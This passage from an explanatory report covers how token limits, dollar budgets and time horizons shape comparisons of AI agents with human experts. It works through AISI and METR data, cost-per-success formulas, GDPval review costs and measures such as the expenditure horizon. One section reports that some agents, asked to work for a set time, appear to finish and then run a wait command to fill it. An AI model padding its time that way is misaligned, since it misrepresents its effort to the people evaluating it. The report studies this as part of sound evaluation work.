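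When the token limit ends a run on a long task, the curve-fitting method counts the run as a failure, which shortens the fitted horizon. AISI measured this effect by counting every success that took more than a given number of tokens as a failure and refitting the horizon. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar comparison on 291 cybersecurity tasks, whose completion times were based on the work of ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the result for GPT-5.3 Codex.

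| Agent | Success rate | Horizon at the lower limit | Horizon at the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model (AISI) | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours at 50 million |
| The current frontier (AISI) | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours at 50 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |

In all three cases, each doubling of the token limit lengthened the horizon by roughly 50% to 70%. Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024 (report quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). At that rate, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from 2 to 10 million tokens lengthened its horizon as much as about ten months of progress would.

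The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. It is good evidence that the horizon is much longer than two hours, but not that it is 14 hours rather than 10 or 20.

The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the extra tokens lengthened the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months.

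### The case for a low limit

AISI nevertheless uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, models succeed so often on its tasks that it cannot calculate a horizon. Fitting the curve requires some failures. Giving every model the same limit and the same simple scaffold also lets AISI compare models released more than a year apart.

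Even this limit now causes few failures on the longest tasks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. GPT-5.5 also solved the remaining one on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Apart from GPT-5.5's failures on that task, any failures that lower these models' time horizons must come from shorter tasks. AISI says that some of the latest models are at the edge of what the task set can measure.

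AISI acknowledges that the token limit makes models look less capable than they are. In its example, a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. This matters a great deal if a government uses the results to judge risk, because an attacker can buy the additional tokens without any technical skill.

A low limit also changes what the test measures. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest. A model that reduces its token use this much will score higher under a tight limit even if it can't solve any new tasks. The published trend therefore reflects both growing ability and falling token use. Evaluators could avoid this problem and still tell the models apart by using longer, harder tasks. AISI is building such tasks, but they are expensive to make and to time people on.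 In the meantime, evaluators can report the horizon at several limits, as AISI has begun to do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing all models over the same wide range of budgets.

### How many tokens are enough?

Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose that every run uses its full budget and that the agent succeeds in 1% of runs with 1 million tokens, 20% with 5 million and 30% with 20 million. The agent then uses 100 million tokens per success at the smallest budget, 25 million at the middle one and 67 million at the largest. When AISI and Irregular plotted the cost per success for difficult tasks, it fell and then rose as the budget grew. It rises because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is pursuing a hopeless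 idea.

AISI suggests the lowest point of the curve as a way to measure ability without overspending. That limit is sensible for somebody who wants the work done cheaply, but in the example it would miss a third of the successes that the agent achieves with 20 million tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a serious attacker could easily afford. An evaluator who wants to know what such an attacker could do has to continue past the lowest point until the success rate stops rising.

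## What must a budget state for a fair comparison with people?

To compare an agent fairly with a person, evaluators have to state everything each may use on the task and what it costs. A token limit covers only part of the agent's costs and has no equivalent for a person.

### What a full budget contains

A full budget gives the following for both sides:

- The number of tokens the agent may use, with separate prices for reading and writing, and the person's hours and wage.
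- Calendar time as well as working time. A person with 16 hours of work can spread them over several days and think about the problem in between, while an agent can work through the night.
- Computing for experiments. These made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs in METR's test on a language-model training problem.
- The number of submissions and queries to the scorer, and what the scorer returns.
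- The number of copies that work in parallel, and who or what picks the best result.
- Tools, including internet access and a clock. For the person, this includes any AI assistance, since a person who uses an agent may do much better or worse than one who works alone.
- What each worker knows about the limits and the scoring rule.

People and agents may work differently when they know their budget and scoring rule. Suppose somebody working on cuda_backtesting, the task of making a trading program 30 times as fast, has reached 28 times with an hour left. A risky rewrite makes sense if only 30 counts, but if every improvement earns credit, it is safer to keep the working version and look for small gains. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and scoring rule, though it does not know how much difference this makes. In its time-horizon work, METR generally gives both the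 same instructions, but it pays people a bonus for speed, which gives them a reason to stop that the agents lack.

Evaluators also need to specify whether a limit applies to each task or to the average across tasks. If the average is limited to $10, an agent can spend $30 on a hard task by spending less on easy ones, whereas a $10 limit on each task would force it to abandon the hard one.

Finally, evaluators should record why each run ended. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) point out in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* that a run that stops at its limit shows only that success would have taken longer, if it came at all. An agent that submits wrong work with half its budget left has failed in a different way.

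### Equal hours on RE-Bench

The simplest way to match budgets is to give agents and people the same number of hours. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, the seven machine-learning research problems that it later included in its time-horizon suite. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

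The 32-hour human total combines separate attempts, so it shows what several tries can achieve. One expert with 32 uninterrupted hours might have done better or worse. The agents also cost much less than the experts for the same number of hours, and they wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast. If METR had matched the budgets in dollars, the agents could have run for longer, and their lead might have lasted beyond eight hours of human work.

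These results are for models from late 2024. METR still considered the pattern typical in July 2026, but evaluators now compare agents and people over longer periods. According to METR, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 includes research tasks with human scores from 8 or 40 hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so current agents can probably match the experts' eight-hour results on many RE-Bench problems.

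### What tokens, hours and dollars distort

Tokens are easy to count and useful for comparing a model's performance at different token limits. They are a poor unit for comparing different models, because models split text differently and a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model. They also can't be used to compare a model with a person, because a person's work has no token count.

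Hours can be counted for both people and agents, and they matter to anyone with a deadline, but running parallel copies of an agent adds work without adding time. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can produce several answers at once and take a majority vote in about the time one answer takes. The vote still costs several times as much as one answer. In *AgentTime*, three agents each received the same 666 requests to work for a stated time. At list prices, the runs cost about $3,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $9,000 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $12,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

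A budget in dollars can cover tokens, wages and experiments together. METR prefers dollars because an AI company choosing between agents and researchers is deciding how to spend money. But a comparison in dollars can change even if the agent and the person stay the same.

For example, Erol and colleagues estimated the cost of a correct answer when each question goes to either a model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, the cost was $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 and $3.41 with DeepSeek-R1. With Indian wages for the experts, it fell to $1.29 with o1 and $0.84 with R1. R1 became the cheaper choice, although neither model's answers or prices had changed. The likely reason is that R1 left more of the work to experts, which added less to the cost once their wages were lower.

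A cost comparison needs to state the date of its prices as well as the place, because prices change over time. On the same competition problems, the lowest available cost of a correct answer halved about every seven months between May 2024 and February 2025.

### From a token count to a cost ratio

The cost ratio is the agent's cost divided by the person's cost for the same task:

r = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + E_A) / (Lh + E_H)

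N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of tokens the agent reads and writes, and p₁ and p₂ are their prices. L is the person's hourly wage, and h is the number of hours worked. E_A and E_H are the costs of the agent's and the person's experiments.

Suppose an agent uses 8 million tokens on cuda_backtesting, reading 7.5 million and writing 0.5 million. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, the agent's tokens cost 7.5 × $3 + 0.5 × $15 = $30. Eight hours of human work at $150 an hour cost $1,200, so the agent's tokens cost 2.5% as much as the human's work, excluding the cost of running experiments.

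Both the price and the wage can vary a lot. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's price. The wage of $150 is METR's figure for a junior AI researcher. Patwardhan and colleagues used median US wages for the occupations in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Their averages imply about $54 an hour, which they note probably understates the cost of experts as experienced as theirs.

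| Price per million tokens (read / written) | Agent's cost | Ratio at $150 an hour | Ratio at $54 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 / $15 | $30 | 2.5% | 7% |
| $6 / $30 | $60 | 5% | 14% |
| $15 / $75 | $150 | 12.5% | 35% |

The budget should also state separately how many tokens the agent read and how many it wrote, because the two are priced differently. If the evaluator publishes only the total of 8 million tokens, a reader might use the average of the two prices, $9 per million, and calculate a cost of $72 instead of $30.

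The cost of running experiments can affect the comparison more than any of these factors. If the agent uses 40 hours of GPU time at $3 an hour and the person uses 10, the agent's total cost rises from $30 to $150 and the person's from $1,200 to $1,230. The agent's cost goes from 2.5% of the person's to 12%, and four fifths of it is now GPU time.

### The cost of a success

The ratio above is for one attempt, and attempts often fail. Erol and colleagues account for this with the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct solution:

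v = C / R

C is the average cost of an attempt, and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get one success. An agent that costs $30 per attempt therefore has a cost-of-pass of $60 if it succeeds half the time, and $300 if it succeeds one time in ten.

The cost of a human attempt should also be divided by the human success rate. Erol and colleagues assume that qualified experts are nearly always right, which is reasonable for the exam questions they used, but people often fail at METR's longer tasks. If half of all attempts at cuda_backtesting failed after a full eight hours, each human success would cost $2,400 on average, not $1,200.

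The formula can be badly wrong when retries are not independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest, as GPT-5 does on tasks near its time horizon. Suppose also that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks and that each attempt costs $30. It then succeeds in half of all attempts, so the formula gives $60 per success. The table shows what happens if its user retries each failed task up to a maximum number of attempts.

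| Maximum attempts per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Tasks solved if retries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $60 | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | $92 | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | $195 | 99.9% |

If retries were independent, the cost would stay at $60 no matter how many times the user tried. But in the example, most of the later attempts go to tasks that the agent can never solve.

Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the cost-of-pass separately for each problem. But a problem with no successful runs then has an infinite cost, and a few runs aren't enough to distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each run fails all six runs 53% of the time. Including a human expert as an alternative to the agent keeps the average cost finite.

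The formula also assumes that recognising a success costs nothing. Erol and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by instructing a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to guess at random on multiple-choice science questions. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the cost-of-pass is four times the price of a guess, or $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best real model with an expert as the alternative. The guesses are worthless, because nobody can tell which ones are right without knowing the answers. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding guessers, or requiring the same answer several times with the options in a different order.

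If each attempt costs C to run and K to check, and a fraction R of attempts succeed, the average cost per success is (C + K) / R. For example, a half-hour check by someone who earns $150 an hour costs $75. An agent that costs $30 per attempt and succeeds half the time then costs $210 per success, of which $150 pays for checking.

### Paying for review and rework

Patwardhan and colleagues included these costs in their comparison of models with professionals. On GDPval's 220 published tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. If an expert has the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally when the result is not good enough, the expected cost is

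M + K + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, K is the cost of the review, H is the cost of the expert's own work and w is the model's win rate. GPT-5's work beat the expert's in 39% of comparisons, and a run cost less than a dollar. The total is therefore about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307.

| Model | Win rate | Cost advantage before review | With one try | With repeated tries |
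|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o was over 5,000 times cheaper than an expert before counting review, but using it would have raised the total cost. A model saves money in this calculation only if its win rate exceeds (M + K) / H, the combined cost of the model and the review divided by the cost of the expert. That ratio is about 24% here. Cheaper tokens would barely lower it, because the reviewer's time accounts for nearly all of M + K. Even a model that always won would be only about four times cheaper than an expert if someone reviewed all its output.

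The calculation is too harsh on the models because it assumes that any work that does not beat the expert's must be redone, even though some of it is usable. When other experts rated the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the non-winning work had to be redone, GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper than an expert, not 1.18 times. Patwardhan and colleagues add that an expert who retries would also improve the instructions and review faster with practice.

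Other simplifications favour the models. The figures for repeated tries assume that a model is as likely to win on the second try as on the first, which is doubtful if there are tasks it can't do. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes, though experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic. One simplification favours the expert, whose own work is assumed to need no review and always be good enough. Better models will need less rework, but the cost of review will fall only if people review less or faster.

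### Have agents become more expensive relative to people?

Time horizons could be growing partly because companies spend more and more on each task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* argued in December 2025 that this was happening. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the horizon. If it costs $20 to run a model on a task of that length, and the task takes people two hours, the model's hourly cost is $10, however long the model itself runs.

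Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how the time horizons of several models rise with the money available per task. Each model's hourly cost is lowest at a particular horizon, and that minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Beyond that horizon, the hourly cost rises. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and it priced OpenAI's newer models at the rates for o1, an older, expensive model.

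A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the estimated token cost of each model's successful runs on tasks near its horizon with the cost of human work. For the latest models, the median token cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this ratio had not risen as horizons grew. The reanalysis also recalculated horizons, counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of human wages. Even with a cap of 1/32, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as without a cap.

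The two results differ mainly because Ord used the spending limit and the reanalysis used actual spending. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But the chart shows a horizon in that range only when the limit is above $10 per task, because the fitted curve also depends on successes on much longer tasks, which need the higher limit. Dividing the whole limit by the horizon therefore includes money that the agent spent only on long tasks in the cost of a short one. The reanalysis found that this raised hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

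The reanalysis is the better guide to what users pay at a model's horizon, but the 3% figure understates the full cost because it covers only successful runs, which tend to be cheaper. Including failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but only a little for most other models. At a 50% success rate, if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, including them would double the ratio to 6%. The token costs are also approximate, because METR's data give only the total number of tokens per run.

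Ord's concern still applies to a model's most expensive successes. Recent models can reach longer horizons if evaluators raise the limits, but the extra successes will cost more than the earlier ones. Neither calculation includes the cost of review. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work cost 24% as much as having an expert do it, about eight times the 3% spent on the agent's tokens.

### Can agents keep to a requested time?

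An evaluator can stop an agent at a time limit but cannot make it use all the time available. *AgentTime* tested how well agents follow an instruction to work for a full stated period. It set three different periods for each of 222 tasks, ranging overall from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%.

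Fable's working time depended mostly on the task rather than on the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When the requested time increased sixteenfold, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5 times and Astra 12 times. The requested time affected Fable much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed the results much less than switching models did.

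An agent asked to work for a set time may fill some of it without working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs classified from their records, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. Asking for more time also usually did not raise the score. For each agent, the longest and shortest requested times produced the same score on nearly two thirds of tasks, and the longest produced a higher score on about a quarter. Some gains were large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

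If an agent submits after one hour of an eight-hour budget, its score does not show what it could have done in eight hours. Evaluators should therefore report the time used as well as the time allowed. They should also state whether the agent had a clock. When asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with timestamps and other clues, and by a factor of 5.4 without them.

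*AgentTime* used only one wording of the instruction and ran each combination of agent, task and requested time once. It also asked agents to keep working for the full requested time, whereas most budgets set a maximum. An agent that stops early despite this request might still be good at finishing before a deadline.

### A specimen budget statement

The budget statement below is for cuda_backtesting and uses invented figures. The agent and the human have the same dollar limit, which covers spending on experiments. The statement gives quantities as well as prices, so readers can recalculate the costs when prices or wages change.

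| Item | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | One named model and scaffold, six runs | Five engineers, new to the program |
| Total limit per attempt | $1,260 | $1,260 |
| Price of labour, December 2026 | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | $150 an hour |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 8 working hours within 3 days |
| Experiments | Up to 20 GPU hours at $3 an hour | Up to 20 GPU hours at $3 an hour |
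| Scorer | Five queries that return the speed-up; the last submission counts | Five queries that return the speed-up; the last submission counts |
| Parallel copies | None | None |
| Tools | Command line and clock, no internet | Command line, editor and clock, no internet or AI assistance |
| Information given | All limits and the scoring rule | All limits and the scoring rule |
| Review, charged separately | 30 minutes per final submission, $75 | 30 minutes per final submission, $75 |
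| Actual use | Median $150 and 3 hours; one run reached a limit | Median $1,020 and 6.6 hours; one person ran out of time |

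## Which measures can replace the pass-or-fail time horizon?

No single measure can replace the pass-or-fail time horizon for every purpose. METR's July 2026 catalogue has ten measures, including the time horizon, and each summarises a different part of the agent's and the person's score curves. Changing the measure can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents.

An invented example shows how each measure works. On an optimisation task, spending x dollars gets the agent a score of s_A(x) = √x and the person a score of s_H(x) = x/100. A score of s therefore costs the agent s² dollars and the person 100s dollars. For both, spending includes everything used on the task, such as tokens, wages and experiments.

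| Expenditure | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 1 |
| $400 | 20 | 4 |
| $2,500 | 50 | 25 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $22,500 | 150 | 225 |

### Measures that use only the agent's curve

Most benchmarks report the **score at a fixed expenditure**, s_A(x̄), where x̄ is a budget the evaluator picks. This measure needs no human data. METR considers it sufficient for most purposes if the curve of score against expenditure levels off early. In the example the curve keeps rising, from a score of 20 at $400 to 50 at $2,500.

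The **score at the plateau** is s_A(x) at the smallest x where the slope of the curve falls below a chosen limit. It suits agents that level off at different budgets, but it requires the curve to level off. If the curve is √x, its slope, 1/(2√x), keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the reported score depends on the limit. An evaluator who stops when another dollar adds less than 0.025 points will report 20 at $400, while a limit of 0.005 points gives 100 at $10,000.

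The evaluator can also fix the score and report the **expenditure needed to reach it**, s_A⁻¹(s̄). A score of 30 costs the agent $900. This measure is common in studies of how fast AI is getting cheaper. It misses some progress because new models also reach scores that older ones could not reach at any price, as McFadyen and colleagues found on several benchmarks. It would capture all progress if each new model simply reached the same scores as the last for a fixed fraction of the cost. The measure is infinite for an agent that never reaches the target score.

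**Returns to expenditure** describe how fast the score grows with the budget. On some tasks each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, and the evaluator reports that number. On others each doubling multiplies the score by about the same factor. The evaluator then reports the elasticity,

e = d ln s_A / d ln x

which is the percentage gain in score for a 1% increase in expenditure. The agent's elasticity is 0.5, so doubling its budget multiplies its score by 1.41. The person's elasticity is 1. Estimating either number takes scores over a wide range of budgets, and some curves fit neither pattern. An elasticity also gives no information about the level of the scores, since an agent that scored √x/10 would have the same elasticity as this one.

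In a study of repeated sampling that METR quotes, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold. When no program could check the answers, common methods of choosing one gave no further improvement after several hundred samples.

The **score net of cost** requires a judgement about what a point is worth. If U(s, x) is the value of getting a score of s for x dollars, the net score ŝ is defined by

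U(ŝ, 0) = max U(s_A(x), x)

where the maximum is over all budgets x. In words, ŝ is the free score that would be as good as using the agent with the best possible budget. Suppose a point is worth $40. The best budget is then $400, which buys 20 points worth $800 and leaves a gain of $400, as much as 10 free points. If a point is worth $200, the best budget is $10,000 and the net score is 50. Users who value points differently will get different net scores from the same agent.

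### Converting the score into human effort

The other five measures compare the agent with a person, which makes them easier to interpret. METR also says that if an agent's human-equivalent effort were stable across tasks, one could predict its result on a new task from how long the task takes people.

For the **binary time horizon**, the evaluator records a pass on a task if the agent's score on its budget x̄_A reaches the threshold s̄, that is, if s_A(x̄_A) ≥ s̄. The evaluator needs only one point on the human curve, the effort x_H* = s_H⁻¹(s̄) at which a person reaches the same threshold. METR fits its logistic curve to such results on many tasks. With a threshold of 30, the human effort is $3,000, or 20 hours at $150 an hour. On a budget of $400, the agent scores 20 and fails. It would pass on $900, and on the person's $3,000 it would score 55.

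The **continuous time horizon** keeps the agent's score and looks up what a person would have to spend to match it:

s_H⁻¹(s_A(x̄_A))

At $400 the agent scores 20. Humans need $2,000 of work, a little over 13 hours, to reach the same score. The evaluator now needs the human curve over the whole range of scores that agents reach.

This measure still depends on the agent's budget. With $2,500 instead of $400, the same agent would be credited with $5,000 of human work. The measure also becomes erratic where the human curve is nearly flat. If people improved by only one point between their tenth hour and their thirtieth, one point of noise in the agent's score could move its horizon by 20 hours. If the agent outscores every person, there is no equivalent human effort.

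### The crossing point and the largest saving

The **expenditure horizon** avoids having to choose a budget or a threshold. It is the largest equal budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the person:

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here sup, the supremum, is the upper end of the set of budgets that meet the condition. In the example, √x = x/100 when √x = 100, so the expenditure horizon is $10,000. The agent scores higher than the person on budgets below that and lower on budgets above it. At $150 an hour, $10,000 is about 67 hours of work, but METR finds the conversion to hours awkward when much of the money goes on experiments.

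To find the crossing, evaluators have to run agents at budgets up to the point where people overtake them, and estimate what human progress costs, at least near that point. The measure works best where progress is fairly smooth. If progress comes in rare breakthroughs months apart, both curves are hard to estimate.

An expenditure horizon of $10,000 is easy to mistake for advice to spend $10,000 on the agent. By then the agent's last dollar adds 0.005 points, half of what a dollar of human work adds. A buyer who can employ both should switch earlier, and the **expenditure saving** identifies when:

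Δx = max {s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x}

The expression in braces is the cost of the human work that the agent replaces, minus the cost of the agent. Here it equals 100√x − x, which is $1,600 at a budget of $400, peaks at $2,500 at a budget of $2,500, where the two curves have the same slope, and falls to zero at $10,000. A company that wants a score of 100 can spend $2,500 on the agent to reach 50 and $5,000 on a person for the other 50 points. It pays $7,500 in total, while either worker alone would cost $10,000.

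That calculation assumes a person can take over the agent's work and still gain a point for every $100. The saving will be smaller if the agent's code is hard to understand, or if the agent has already used the ideas the person would have tried first. METR thinks the saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to explain and to estimate statistically.

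The **relative cost at a fixed score** divides the person's cost by the agent's:

s_H⁻¹(s̄) / s_A⁻¹(s̄)

In the example, the ratio is 100s̄/s̄², or 100/s̄. The agent is 5 times cheaper at a score of 20, twice as cheap at 50 and no cheaper at 100. A claim that an agent is "five times cheaper than a person" therefore means little without the score. The ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is the other stretched along the expenditure axis. It is undefined at scores that the agent or the person cannot reach.

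### Why the measures can rank agents differently

We can compare the agent in the example, P, with an agent Q that scores 4√x up to a maximum of 40. Q reaches that maximum after spending only $100.

| Measure | Agent P | Agent Q | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $400 | 20 | 40 | Q |
| Score at $2,500 | 50 | 40 | P |
| Expenditure to reach 30 | $900 | $56 | Q |
| Expenditure to reach 50 | $2,500 | Never reaches it | P |
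| Continuous time horizon at $400 | $2,000 | $4,000 | Q |
| Expenditure horizon | $10,000 | $4,000 | P |
| Largest expenditure saving | $2,500 | $3,900 | Q |
| Relative cost at 20 | 5 | 80 | Q |

Q is better at cheap, quick gains, and P is better at long efforts. Combining these strengths into a single number requires weighing one against the other, and each measure does this differently. The expenditure horizon depends only on the point where an agent's curve meets the human one, so Q gets no credit for having reached 40 at a cost of $100 instead of $4,000, whereas under the saving it gets nearly full credit. The saving and the expenditure horizon are almost equal for a curve like Q's, which rises quickly and then flattens.

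The better choice depends on whether a person can take over the work. With $5,000 and nobody to take over, P reaches 71 and Q stays at 40. If a person can take over, the final result is 89 when they follow Q and 75 when they follow P. The expenditure saving is therefore the right guide only when a person can take over, and is misleading otherwise.

Measures can also disagree about whether a gap between agents is closing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, and show that the answer can depend on the scale. Any score with a maximum, such as a success rate, must eventually converge if both models keep improving towards that maximum. A time horizon has no maximum. If a task consists of n independent steps, each with an error rate of ε, the longest task an agent completes with probability q has about

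n = −ln q / ε

steps. Suppose one agent has an error rate of 10% per step and another 1%, and that a few years later the rates are 1% and 0.01%. The gap in success on a single step has shrunk from nine percentage points to one. The 50% horizons have gone from about 7 and 69 steps to about 69 and 6,900, so the gap has grown enormously.

Both descriptions are correct, and Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice between them with two software engineers. One checks the agent's code after every few hours of human-equivalent work and wants it to be right at each check. For that engineer, the advantage of an expensive model eventually disappears. The other wants to hand over the longest possible tasks and will keep benefiting from better models. The argument about scales does not depend on the steps being independent.

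### Why agents may win small budgets and lose large ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for the crossing. Possible improvements to a program are like apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly and can reach them all. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

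apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the agent, and the rates r_H and r_A measure how fast each of them picks. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose half the apples are low, and that for each $1,000 spent the agent's rate is 1 and the person's is 0.1.

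| Expenditure | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 43% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 49% | 33% |
| $6,900 | 50% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |

The agent is far ahead at first and then runs out of apples it can reach. The person catches up at about $6,900, which is the agent's expenditure horizon on this tree.

The table also shows why running the agent twice does not double its gain. The agent picks 43% of the apples with the first $2,000 and only another 6% with the next $2,000. Starting the second run from scratch and combining the apples from both runs would not help, because the second run would mostly find the same ones. A person, by contrast, picks 18% of the remaining apples with each $2,000. So if one run of an agent does as well as one person working for a week, two runs will not do as well as two people.

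With both available, the cheapest plan is to start with the agent and switch to the person when their next dollars would achieve equally much. That happens at an agent expenditure of

x̄_A = (1/r_A) ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

provided λr_A is larger than r_H, since otherwise the agent is never worth using. In the example this is about $2,200, less than a third of the expenditure horizon. Afterwards the person continues at the same proportional rate as before. The agent has made a one-off contribution and has not sped up later human work.

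An expenditure horizon also depends on who worked on the problem before. Earlier human work removes high and low apples in the same proportion, so the curves still cross at $6,900. But if an earlier agent has spent $2,000, few low apples are left, and an identical agent has a horizon of only about $400. Evaluators who start from a program from the internet need to know whether agents have already worked on it, because otherwise a capable agent could look almost useless.

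Cunningham and Shetty support the model with cases from 2025 and early 2026. In one, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that together produced a gain of about 11%. Most were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy described them as real improvements he had missed, though not groundbreaking research. Such cases show that agents can improve on well-studied programs with modest changes. They do not establish the highest level of performance today's agents can reach, and the post's estimates of the human work that agents could replace in March 2026 range from about a week to about a month.

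The model assumes that each search finds apples at random, although people can direct their attention to where they expect results. It has no separate limit on experiments, which can slow both agents and people, and it leaves out agents that help people work faster. A stronger AI model also raises λ, so a horizon measured with one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Curves that run nearly parallel

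A crossing point is hard to locate when the two curves meet at a narrow angle. In the original example, overestimating the agent's scores by 10% raises its expenditure horizon from $10,000 to $12,100. If an agent has the same true horizon but a curve almost as straight as the person's, with an elasticity of 0.9, the same error raises its horizon to about $26,000. In general, if the human curve is a straight line, multiplying the agent's scores by k multiplies the horizon by k^(1/(1−e)), where e is the agent's elasticity. The exponent grows without limit as e approaches 1.

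Errors in the estimated cost of human work have similar effects. METR argues that comparisons between agents should mostly hold despite such errors, because rescaling the human curve would change all horizons by the same proportion if the agents had equal elasticities. Agents P and Q have different elasticities. If a point of human progress costs $200 and not $100, P's horizon quadruples to $40,000 while Q's only doubles to $8,000. P is still ahead, but its horizon is now 5 times Q's instead of 2.5 times.

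A different crossing measure shows how large the errors can get. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits one success curve to a model's results and another to METR's human data, and takes the task length where the curves cross as the model's horizon. The model is more reliable than the people in METR's study on tasks shorter than this. The post finds that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

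Comparing agents with people's actual reliability is a sensible aim. But if both curves have METR's logistic form, they cross at

log₂ t = (a_A − a_H) / (b_A − b_H)

where t is the human time, a is the general level of each curve and b is its slope. The formula divides by the difference between the slopes, which METR's data determine poorly. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.4, and an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If the agent's slope is 0.6, the curves cross at 228 hours. If it is 0.45, they cross at about 600 years.

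Numbers of that size do appear in public discussion, as in the LessWrong forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, whose figure is more than 800,000 years. A commenter suspected that the figure had more to do with surprisingly poor results on some much shorter tasks. The human curve is also a problem, because METR's pay scheme gave people reasons to quit early. A rapidly growing crossing point may show only that the two slopes are becoming similar.

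### When the agent is ahead at every budget

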